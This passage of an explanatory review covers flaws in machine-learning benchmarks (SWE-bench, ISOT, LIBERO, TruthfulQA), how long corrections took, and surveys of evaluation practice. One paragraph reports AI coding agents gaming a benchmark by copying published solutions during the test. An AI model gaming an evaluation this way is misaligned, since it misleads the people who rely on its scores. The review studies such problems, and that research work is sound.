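Many of these 480 tasks needed only a small change to the grading files, so not all were broken in OpenAI's sense. But most of the flaws could cause correct work to fail. One task's instructions, for example, did not say that a program should drop the ending ".app" from a name. No system had passed that task before, but all five that the team compared passed it once the instructions mentioned the ending. Scores on the repaired benchmark were very high, and an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks.

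Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, looked for the opposite error, passes that a model had not earned. An AI agent compared each successful patch with the instructions and wrote extra tests for requirements that the patch might have missed. It kept only tests that the developers' own solution passed. A second agent then threw out any that demanded more than the instructions did. If a patch failed one of the tests that were left, the researchers no longer counted it as a success:

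| Benchmark | Original score (%) | Passes rejected (%) | Score after rejections (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 80.5 | 7.6 | 74.4 |
| Pro | 51.4 | 29.2 | 36.4 |
| DeepSWE | 45.7 | 43.5 | 25.8 |

The Verified and Pro scores are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while the DeepSWE score combines several models. DeepSWE was a newer benchmark whose designers wrote the tests by hand to avoid weak ones.

The method removes undeserved passes but doesn't correct undeserved failures, so the last column is not a better estimate of ability. The method also fails any patch that mishandles even one rare case, and what counts as a requirement is partly a matter of judgement. A shortcut version reused each test on other patches for the same task, and the full method confirmed only about half of its rejections.

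Yao and colleagues' stricter standard probably explains much of the difference from the V2 audit, in which weak tests were the main problem in only 34 tasks. The audit's engineers asked whether the tests missed part of the requested change, while Yao and colleagues looked for any error in each patch. A search like theirs would probably find errors in some of the solutions behind the 99.4%.

Agents could also raise their scores by copying published solutions during the test. Dan and colleagues found 351 tasks that one leading model had passed this way. When they blocked the copying, the model still passed 237 of them, about two thirds. As with the text-only answers in visual question answering, the model had used a shortcut on many tasks it could solve without one.

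### Which tests people use now

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, had already dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 because of the copying, The Decoder reports. It switched to DeepSWE, which has 113 problems in five languages. DeepSWE's instructions are much shorter than Pro's, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. With the switch, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

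The index soon dropped DeepSWE too. Artificial Analysis' *Methodik des Coding Agent Index* describes version 1.5, which still included it. Version 2.1, described in *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, instead uses FrontierCode-AA 2.0 and two other tests. FrontierCode also tests whether the code meets the standards of a well-run project.

The older benchmarks remain in use. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the test "Flawed", but the research group still runs 484 of its tasks. Dan and colleagues wrote in October that companies still widely reported Pro scores when releasing models. SWE-bench's creators have moved on to harder problems, and in May 2026 they announced ProgramBench on the SWE-bench website. It requires models to write whole programs from scratch.

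Newer tests still leave room for improvement, and the winner depends on what they measure. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 produced working solutions for 56.8% of the tasks and Anthropic's Fable 5 for 46.5%. When the score also took account of good design, Fable 5 led by 29.1% to 15.9%. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, any hidden requirements in its tests and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks.

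### How much the models improved

Coding models improved a lot over these years, and the broken tasks can't explain the whole rise on Pro. GPT-5 solved about 170 tasks (23.3%) and Mythos 5 solved 587 (80.3%), a difference of 417. Even if Mythos 5 passed all 249 tasks that the engineers called broken and GPT-5 passed none of them, Mythos 5 solved 168 more of the other tasks than GPT-5 did. Some of that gain may have come from better agent software, since Scale AI had tested GPT-5 with a standard set-up, and some from memory or copying.

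The scores on Pro V2 are better evidence because the test prevented copying, although models may still have remembered some of the fixes. Other reports describe work that no benchmark had published in advance. Anthropic relays one from the payments company Stripe, which said that Fable 5 took a day to make a change throughout a program of 50 million lines and estimated that a team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand.

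## How long corrections took and who made them

Critics took anywhere from no time to about three and a half years to publish the artifacts behind the nine claims.

| Case | Claim | First sign of trouble | Published correction | Correction time | Who made it | Test that exposed the artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual question answering | May 2015 | May 2015, in the same paper | Nov 2015 | 6 months | Team with two of the benchmark's creators | Model given only the question |
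| Natural language inference | Aug 2015 | 2016, student project | Mar 2018 | 31 months | Team with one of the dataset's creators | Model given only the hypothesis |
| Argument comprehension | 2019 | Apr 2018, before the claim | 2019 | None | Authors of the claim | Items with the claim negated |
| Chest X-rays | Nov 2017 | Dec 2017, doubts about labels | July 2018 | 8 months | Outsiders | X-rays from other hospitals |
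| Machine translation | Mar 2018 | None recorded | Aug 2018 | 5 months | Two outside groups | New ratings, split by original language or made on whole articles |
| Object recognition | Mid-2015 | 2015, texture-only classifier | Nov 2018 | About 42 months | Outsiders | Pictures with conflicting shape and texture |
| Cancer diagnosis | Mar 2020 | Mar 2020, implausible species in the results | July 2023 | 41 months | Outsiders, one from the lab behind the software | Recount with human DNA in the database |
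| Mathematical reasoning | Apr 2025 | Apr 2025, in the same paper | June 2025 | 2 months | Team with an author of the claim | Random rewards |
| Software engineering | Oct 2023 | Aug 2024, OpenAI's screening | Oct 2024 | 12 months | Outsiders | Reading the patches that had passed |

The median correction took eight months. Six corrections came within a year, and the other three took more than two and a half years. Some figures depend on where the count starts. For natural language inference, counting from MultiNLI instead of SNLI would give 11 months. The software row covers the original SWE-bench, but critics reported flaws in SWE-bench Verified after two months and in SWE-bench Pro after five. The object recognition correction is still in dispute.

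### From the first sign to the correction

In two cases, the paper that made the claim also contained the first warning. In visual question answering, a model scored well without seeing the picture, and in mathematical reasoning, a model made a large gain without having any answers marked. In argument comprehension, the warning came more than a year before the claim.

Other warnings took much longer to have an effect. At least 14 months passed between the student project on SNLI and the first published paper on the problem, and about three years between the texture-only classifier and the test images of cats with elephant skin. Luke Oakden-Rayner's early criticism of the chest X-ray data was about a different fault, wrong labels, and another team showed that the networks were recognising hospitals.

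The cancer study's published results included the shrimp virus from the start. Steven Salzberg told Retraction Watch that his group found huge mistakes "almost right away" after downloading the data, so most of the 41 months had probably passed before anyone with the right expertise looked closely.

All nine corrections used public data or publicly available models. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023), in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure*, commended the San Diego team for the open data that had made their criticism possible. But the slow corrections had public data too, so access alone can't explain the difference in speed. The effort the test required can't explain it either, because an off-the-shelf text classifier was enough to expose the problem in SNLI, one of the slowest cases.

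Whether someone already had a rival explanation seems to have mattered more. Language researchers knew about translationese before Microsoft made its claim, so they knew which sentences to separate. But SNLI's creators saw its human-written sentences as an advantage. In object recognition, the critics also needed a new kind of picture, which they couldn't make until style transfer existed.

Four of the nine corrections had an author who had helped produce the claim or the benchmark. Three of those four took six months or less, compared with one of the other five. SWE-bench's creators also helped OpenAI screen the benchmark's software engineering tasks before outsiders reported the flaws that raised scores.

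Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, but one is plausible. Dataset creators know how they made their data, and they can turn a flaw into a new benchmark, as the visual question answering team did. A team that has announced human parity or founded a company on its result has less to gain from a correction.

### Rewards for high scores and for checking

Shared test data began as a way of checking other people's claims. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, trace the practice to the 1960s, when Highleyman and Kamentsky at Bell Labs had 50 people write the alphabet and the digits. They put the 1,800 characters on punch cards and used them to retest published methods for reading handwriting. One method with a reported accuracy of 78.4% got only 19.6% right. Highleyman mailed the data to anyone who asked, but warned that a proper standard should be more complete.

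In the 1980s, a US government programme made shared tests a standard way of judging AI research. Netflix later offered a million dollars for the best recommendation algorithm built on its data. Orr and Kang argue that these steps turned benchmarking into a competition in which researchers pursue the score for its own sake, but they don't measure whether competition delays corrections.

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how far research had gathered around a few datasets. They took their data from Papers With Code, an online catalogue of machine-learning papers, and calculated a Gini coefficient for each research task:

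$$G = \frac{n}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of datasets, $x_i$ is the number of times papers used dataset $i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average of these counts. The result is 0 if papers use all datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. A task with five datasets used 60, 16, 12, 8 and 4 times scores 0.60, which was the median for 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, though by less in language research. Datasets introduced by just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

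Koch and colleagues attribute this concentration partly to the value the field places on record scores on established benchmarks. They also consider some concentration healthy, because researchers need common tests to compare their work. Concentration could help or hinder corrections, since an artifact in a popular dataset affects more papers, but more people could also find it.

Companies' announcements now have almost the opposite problem of using too many different benchmarks. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of these, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. They conclude that companies choose benchmarks more to tell a story of progress than to allow comparison. Their count covers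 announcements rather than the research papers Koch counted, so it doesn't show that research has also spread across more benchmarks. But rivals probably have little reason to examine a benchmark that only one company quotes.

*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which calls for machine-learning conferences to publish refutations, argues that researchers get less credit for checking results than for setting records. In one of its examples, a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, has 2% as many citations as the original. In another, a researcher found that a new training method had outperformed a standard one only because the new method's developers had tuned the standard one badly. He described the error on Twitter but never wrote a paper on it because he thought the field wouldn't value one.

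The big conferences also have no editors who can retract a paper or attach a correction to it. Of the nine claims in the table, only the cancer study, which a journal had published, was retracted.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience, and several of their examples are disputes they took part in. Some corrections do bring recognition, especially when they include a surprising new finding. For example, the 2025 challenge to the texture finding received one of the rarest presentation slots at NeurIPS.

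### Citations after a correction

Most studies of this question concern retracted papers in medicine and biology. Retraction reduces citations by about 60%, according to research reviewed in *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications* (2025). *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) cites a study of biomedical articles in which only 5.4% of the passages citing a paper after its retraction mentioned the retraction.

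*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, a 2026 study, took a random sample of retracted papers and found 397 of them in a citation database. Of these, 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a year or more after their retraction. One paper received 637 of the 2,210 late citations, while the median paper received one. A late citation may be harmless, for example if it mentions the paper only as background. The study confirmed too few citations to estimate how many relied on the retracted results.

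The same study estimated that peS2o, a collection of research papers for training language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. In a sample of 145 of these, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection. Training on peS2o would therefore usually expose a model to a retracted paper's claims but not to the retraction.

Most corrections in machine learning come without a retraction notice, so readers get even less warning. Schaeffer and colleagues point to Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing documents as lists of numbers. The paper has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. Many of those citations may be for the method rather than the disputed results. Reuse of a faulty test is easier to interpret. Two 2026 papers used the original argument comprehension items, seven years after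 Niven and Kao published a repaired set.

### Old failures cited as current ones

People can also keep citing a correction after the systems it describes are obsolete. Bowman (2021) calls this underclaiming in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. He had helped both to build SNLI and to expose its artifacts.

Bowman's main example is a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who altered passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, in a way that fooled models but not people. The best system they studied dropped from 81 to 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 89 on the original and 69 on the same altered version. Yet he found later papers, including an award-winning one from 2020, that cited the 2017 result as evidence about current systems.

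Delays in research make the mistake easy to make. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers analysing pretrained language models from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. The median lag between a model's release and its analysis was nearly three years. On one small test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model of similar design, scored 96%. The sample was small, and the median lag at a later conference was two years, but readers of papers from either conference would have got an outdated picture of what models could do.

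Bowman also warns that scores on benchmarks such as Adversarial NLI are weak evidence of how often a model fails on ordinary text. People wrote the examples to fool a particular model, so that model is bound to score low, and similar models will tend to do badly too.

Bowman says Microsoft's 2018 claim of human parity severely overstated what its system had achieved. He also worries that if critics say a system can't do something people can see it doing, people will stop trusting those critics and ignore their valid warnings about bias or misuse.

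### Claims that survived a check

The nine cases are known because someone found an artifact and published it, so they can't show how often celebrated results depend on artifacts. The table leaves out artifacts nobody has found, and Feng and colleagues showed with their code words that a partial-input test can miss an artifact. It also leaves out claims that critics tested and largely confirmed.

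*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* recounts that statisticians recommended keeping test data locked away, but machine-learning researchers put theirs online and competed on the same items for years. On ImageNet, they might have been choosing models that happened to suit those particular pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by collecting 10,000 new photographs from the same website and period, following the original procedure as closely as possible.

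| Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 65 | 65 |

Every model did worse, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on a similar remake of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures. But the ranking hardly changed. On ImageNet, the new scores followed a simple line:

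$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

A one-point gain on the old pictures meant a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones. If researchers had been adapting their models to the old test set, later models should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they tested the models on only the easiest pictures they had collected, the scores almost exactly matched the original ones.

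This result rules out only one problem with ImageNet. The new photographs came from the same source, so they probably contain the same artifacts, such as the fingers that helped BagNets recognise a tench. A network could therefore keep its rank while relying on the same shortcuts.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, suspected contamination of GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems, so they had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from a language model. Other people who tried to pick the new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected by chance. People also solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain a model's lower score on the new ones.

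Some models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k than on GSM8k, and almost every version of Phi and Mistral did worse. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text also tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Zhang and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that strong models had learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen the test, though their developers might instead have kept GSM8k out of the training text more carefully.

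Even the models that lost accuracy could do some real arithmetic. Phi-2, a small model, dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems. Because the new problems closely imitate GSM8k, the comparison can reveal memorised questions but not a shortcut that works equally well on both sets.

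## Whether evaluation practice changed

After a correction, researchers can repair the faulty dataset, adopt a new check as routine or make narrower claims, and a conference or regulator can impose a rule. All four happened across the nine cases, but only the machine translation case led to a rule that other teams had to follow.

| Case | What followed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Visual question answering | The benchmark's creators paired most questions with a second photograph | Repaired dataset |
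| Natural language inference | Builders of new datasets, such as Adversarial NLI, ran hypothesis-only tests | Routine check |
| Argument comprehension | Niven and Kao added mirror images, but some teams still use the original items | Repaired dataset |
| Chest X-rays | More teams tested their models on patients from other hospitals | Routine check |
| Machine translation | WMT stopped using source texts that were themselves translations | Rule |
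| Object recognition | Cue-conflict pictures became a standard test, which critics now dispute | Routine check |
| Cancer diagnosis | *Nature* retracted the paper with the authors' agreement | Withdrawn claim |
| Mathematical reasoning | Shao's team wrote that gains from random rewards need not be real improvements | Narrower claim |
| Software engineering | Companies screened and repaired the tasks, and OpenAI stopped recommending two versions | Repaired dataset |

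Most of these changes came from people who already knew about the particular artifact. Surveys give a better idea of what other researchers do.

### Surveys of benchmark quality

In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria drawn from earlier research and from interviews with policymakers, developers and researchers. The developers of 14 benchmarks had neither repeated their evaluations nor reported any statistical uncertainty, and the developers of 17 had provided no easy way to reproduce the published results. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, scored lowest, with 5.5 points out of 15, while GPQA, a harder science test, scored 11.0. AI companies reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality, and the UK's AI Safety Institute included both in its testing software.

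The 14 criteria for a benchmark's design include reporting the score of random guessing, but not a partial-input baseline, which is the score of a model given only part of each input. A benchmark could therefore meet all 14 even if models can find the correct answers from part of the input.

A larger review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), examined construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. For the review, 29 experts read 445 leading-conference papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Some evidence of validity appeared in 53.4%, but the reviewers counted as evidence even an author's suggestion that the design came closer to what users want. In 12.3%, all the test items came from whatever data was easy to get.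 These percentages are approximate, because two experts who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

Newer surveys are smaller or cover a narrower field:

- *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) sampled 320 papers from 2024 to 2026 in search of comparisons scored by a language model. About 46% of the eligible papers reported uncertainty and about 20% reported repeating the experiment. A language model extracted these facts, and it agreed with human checkers about 88% of the time.
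- *BenchMarker* (2026) examined 39 papers that had introduced multiple-choice benchmarks since 2013. In 23% of them, the authors reported no quality control at all. Some had taken their questions from human exams and assumed that these were sound.
- *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluations. Eight papers on AI agents averaged 0.38, and four on older, simpler benchmarks averaged 0.66.

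None of these surveys repeated an earlier one, so they can't show whether practice improved. The 46% is not clear evidence of improvement over the 16.0%, because the two figures come from different kinds of paper. The agent papers also had more to disclose, such as the agent's software environment.

Authors' claims seem to have changed little. In *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, Oh (2026) often found the phrase "state-of-the-art" in more than 30% of abstracts from major AI conferences between 2021 and 2025. The phrase usually means that a model has the best average score over several tasks, which can be a weak basis for calling it the best. Suppose model A beats model B by 10 points on one task but loses by 1 point on each of four others. A leads by 1.2 points on average despite losing on 80% of the tasks, and removing the first task would put B ahead.

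Oh checked whether leads on ten public leaderboards were strong enough to support broad claims. A lead passed if it was not tiny compared with how much it varied between tasks, if the leader won more than 60% of the tasks, and if reversing the order would require removing more than a fifth of them. More than half of the comparisons among top models failed at least one of these tests, though that share can be higher than the failure rate on any single test. The result shows that many rankings are too fragile to support a broad claim. It doesn't show how many developers made one, because leaderboards don't record developers' claims.

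### Image-free tests in new datasets

The clearest change is in benchmarks that pair images with questions. Some designers now publish an image-free baseline with the dataset instead of leaving critics to run one later.

*RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues, 2026) used templates to generate questions about CT and MRI scans. For multiple-choice questions about disease, the wrong options were other diseases of the same body part, so a model couldn't eliminate them by recognising the anatomy. Without the scans, models fell to the 25% expected from guessing on multiple-choice questions and scored 2% to 10% on open-ended questions, compared with 11.5% to 33% on two older medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD and SLAKE.

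Butsanets and colleagues concluded that their dataset was free of linguistic shortcuts. Their result does not support so strong a conclusion, because the models they tested had not trained on the dataset's questions. The text-only model that outscored radiologists on ReXVQA had trained on ReXVQA questions.

D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues (2026) built *MMBU*, a benchmark drawn from 410 collections of biomedical images. They also tested models without the images, citing criticism in that year's *Mirage* study as their reason. All five models did better with images, but three still scored between 0.20 and 0.23 without them on multiple-choice questions, slightly above the 0.18 expected by chance. The team took this as a sign that some questions could be answered from the text alone.

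In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) used partial-input tests while writing questions for a benchmark on Polish language and culture. They reworded or removed questions that models could answer without the picture. They also showed models the picture and answer options without the question, and reviewed items that models got right in more than about 60% of these attempts.

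On the finished benchmark, the best model scored 71.5% with the full input and 31.8% without the picture. When the question was hidden instead, its score on multiple-choice items fell only from 65.9% to 56.0%. Often just one option fitted the picture, so the model could choose it without seeing the question. The usual test, which removes the image, would not have revealed this.

### A fake-news benchmark with 99% accuracy

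Some researchers still use datasets with artifacts that a few minutes of checking would reveal. The ISOT corpus, a popular benchmark for detecting fake news, contains 21,417 real articles from Reuters and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Many studies have reported accuracies above 99% on it. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found three obvious artifacts that give away an article's label.

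A model that saw only each article's subject label got a perfect F1 score, because the real and fake articles have no labels in common. The word "Reuters" was another giveaway, appearing in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The corpus also contained thousands of duplicates, and in an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test articles appeared word for word in the training set.

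Removing the agency's name and the duplicates lowered the F1 score of a simple classifier that read only the text from 0.994 to only 0.981. It still scored 0.926 after Verma deleted the 1,000 words it relied on most. Real articles contained "said" and the names of weekdays, as newswire reports do, while fake ones contained web-page phrases such as "featured image". The classifier was recognising the publisher's style, so the publisher was a confounder, as the hospital was for the chest X-rays.

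To see whether the models had learned anything about truth, Verma tested them on increasingly different material. The simple model in the table counts words and word pairs, and DistilBERT is a small relative of BERT:

| Test material | AUC, simple model | AUC, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random ISOT articles | 0.9995 | 1.0000 |
| Later ISOT articles | 0.9993 | 1.0000 |
| ISOT articles with other subject labels | 0.987 | 0.965 |
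| LIAR, statements checked by PolitiFact | 0.562 | 0.569 |

Researchers often recommend testing on later data as a more realistic check, but it revealed nothing here because the publishers kept their styles. On LIAR, both models were close to guessing, and always answering "real" would have been more accurate than either. LIAR's statements average 18 words, while ISOT's articles average about 415, so the change of format may explain part of the drop.

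There was less warning that DistilBERT, the more powerful model, would fail. Its F1 score was 0.9995 on the held-out articles that Verma had used to choose the model, but 0.26 on articles with other subject labels. At its normal threshold, it classified almost all of those articles as fake, although 88% were real.

The experiments with simple models took about twelve minutes on one computer, so a lack of time or computing power can't explain why earlier teams didn't run them. Verma recommends that anyone using this corpus report a baseline without the text, the share of duplicates, the score after training on 1% or 2% of the data, and a test on different topics or sources.

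### Robots, truthfulness and missing evidence

Robotics has had similar problems. In March 2026 alone, 79 papers reported results on LIBERO, a simulated test in which a robot arm follows written instructions. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that couldn't process language. LIBERO uses a fixed list of instructions, so the model needed only the number of the current task. It came within one percentage point of the best published result on three of LIBERO's four parts, and within 6.4 points on the fourth.

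The team had used test scores to pick the best of several saved versions of its model, which somewhat inflates the result. But the same approach scored only 18.8% on another test, RoboCasa, where the best system scored 79.2%, so the weakness isn't common to all robot benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues also examined announcements of record scores on LIBERO. Using the published averages, they could confirm that an improvement was statistically significant in only 19.8% of cases. Some of the other improvements may also be real, but checking would require results for individual attempts, which most papers leave out.

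TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions, shows that an artifact can remain after a test is revised to remove it. Critics had found that a model could often pick the right answer from several options without seeing the question, so in 2025 the test's creators released a version with one true and one false answer to each question. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) described each answer by six surface features, including its length and number of negations. A simple classifier using only these features identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

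Negation was the most useful cue, as "not" was in the argument comprehension task. This is partly because the truthful reply to a question about a misconception is often "no". HaluEval QA, which tests whether a model can recognise invented answers, had a plainer artifact. The invented answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, and the six features gave an AUC of 0.973. A later benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its 14,900 items from HaluEval and has the same problem. But some of the 14 benchmarks Namjoo and colleagues checked had almost no such leakage. For example, the AUC for PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, was 0.509.

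A fact-verification model classifies whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Dataset builders can easily create "insufficient" items by leaving the evidence blank or inserting an unrelated passage. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, tested what models learn from such items. A model trained with a fixed placeholder in place of evidence recognised the placeholder perfectly but failed on all 54 realistic items, in which people had confirmed that the evidence was relevant but inconclusive. It usually labelled that evidence as supporting the claim.

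The researchers deliberately built the placeholder as an extreme case. The model did only somewhat better when trained with unrelated passages, recognising 21.6% of the realistic items. Training with relevant but inconclusive passages raised this to about 69%.

### Deleting or rewriting test items

Namjoo and colleagues repaired TruthfulQA by deleting items. Their program finds the pair of answers that most reinforces the overall pattern, removes that pair and retrains the classifier, then repeats. At the end it restores any pairs it can without bringing the pattern back. The program kept 476 of the 790 pairs, and the classifier's AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.528.

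An older method, adversarial filtering, also deletes the most predictable items, but it bases its predictions on a neural network's internal representation of the text, so it can remove patterns that nobody has named. However, people can't easily tell whether a deleted item contained an artifact or was just easy.

The six-feature method removes only the patterns it measures. According to Namjoo and colleagues, another team had trained a small language model that chose the right TruthfulQA answer 83% of the time when shown only the two options. The model may have used cues that the six features don't capture, though it may also have known some of the facts.

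A contrast set keeps the original items and adds copies with small edits that change the right answer, much like the paired photographs in VQA v2 and the mirror-image arguments. One disadvantage compared with deletion is that people have to check the correct answer to every edited item.

Both methods face a difficulty that Gardner and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, expressed mathematically. They argue that in any language-understanding task, every correlation between a simple feature and the label is spurious. No single word should make one label more likely than another:

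$$P(\text{label} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{1}{\text{number of labels}}$$

This is a strict standard. It would count "no" as an artifact in TruthfulQA even where "no" is the natural reply. It is also very hard to meet, because it applies to every word at once, and balancing one feature can unbalance another. An invented set of 100 true and 100 false sentences shows how:

| | True, long | True, short | False, long | False, short |
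|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "not" | 10 | 10 | 45 | 15 |
| Without "not" | 40 | 40 | 5 | 35 |

In a set of 100 true and 100 false sentences, calling every sentence with "not" false and every other sentence true is right for 140 of the 200, or 70%. Length doesn't help, because half the true sentences and half the false ones are long. A designer then deletes 40 of the false sentences with "not" and 40 of the true sentences without it, keeping the mix of long and short sentences the same within each of those two groups. "Not" then appears in 20 of the 60 remaining true sentences and 20 of the 60 remaining false ones, so it no longer helps predict which are true. But 30 of the true sentences are long, compared with 20 of the false ones, so calling long sentences true and short ones false is now right for 70 of 120, or 58%.

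The designer could balance length too, but real sentences have thousands of features. VQA-CP is one repair that had this side effect.

Gardner and colleagues also found that larger datasets are more likely to contain artifacts. A slight imbalance that could be due to chance in a few hundred examples becomes a reliable clue in half a million. They advise dataset designers to influence the writers less, for instance by prompting them with pictures or random words instead of text. However, pictures can also lead writers into habits, as the questions about clock towers showed.

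### Hidden test items and AI reviewers

A more direct remedy for contamination is to keep the test items off the internet. D'Cunha and colleagues published 3,162 of their hardest questions and kept 9,303 private. All nine models they compared did worse on the private questions. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, scored 33.8% on the public set and 29.8% on the private one. The team warns against reading much into the gap, because the two sets draw on different image collections. In the Polish benchmark, 29% of the pictures came from the question writers' own collections, so models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

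Private test items can still contain artifacts, but outsiders can't check for them. Keeping tests private removes the openness that all nine corrections relied on.

AI systems can take over part of the checking. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, replaced the wrong options in multiple-choice questions with the names of cities, which should make the right answer obvious. Questions that models still got wrong went to a person, who checked them for ambiguity or a mistake in the answer key. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, wrote a program that estimates whether each question needs the picture, the text or both.

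Finding flaws in a whole study is harder. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested several AI systems on ten papers in which a researcher had planted 100 errors. Seven of the errors were missed by every system, and all the systems struggled with errors of omission. This matters for artifacts because the omission is often a test the researchers never ran, such as a hypothesis-only baseline or a trial at another hospital. The systems also reported problems that didn't exist, so an expert still had to check their findings.

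### Checklists and a place for refutations

REFORMS, a checklist that Kapoor, Narayanan and 17 other researchers drew up for scientists who use machine learning, has 32 items in eight sections, including a section on leakage. Authors have to explain, for example, how they kept training and test data apart. This helps them catch mistakes they would recognise but have overlooked, though it helps less when they believe a step is harmless, as the San Diego cancer team believed its normalisation was.

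In June 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that each major machine-learning conference create a separate "Refutations and Critiques" track, with its own review principles, where researchers could publish challenges to earlier papers. As an example submission, they included a critique of a paper selected for an oral presentation at that year's ICLR conference.

A year later, Oh was still asking conferences for a more modest step, guidelines requiring authors to match their claims to their evidence. The necessary statistics require no new experiments, and researchers have known about the problem for years. But authors who drop the phrase "state-of-the-art" on their own still compete with others who keep it, so Oh argues conferences have to act.
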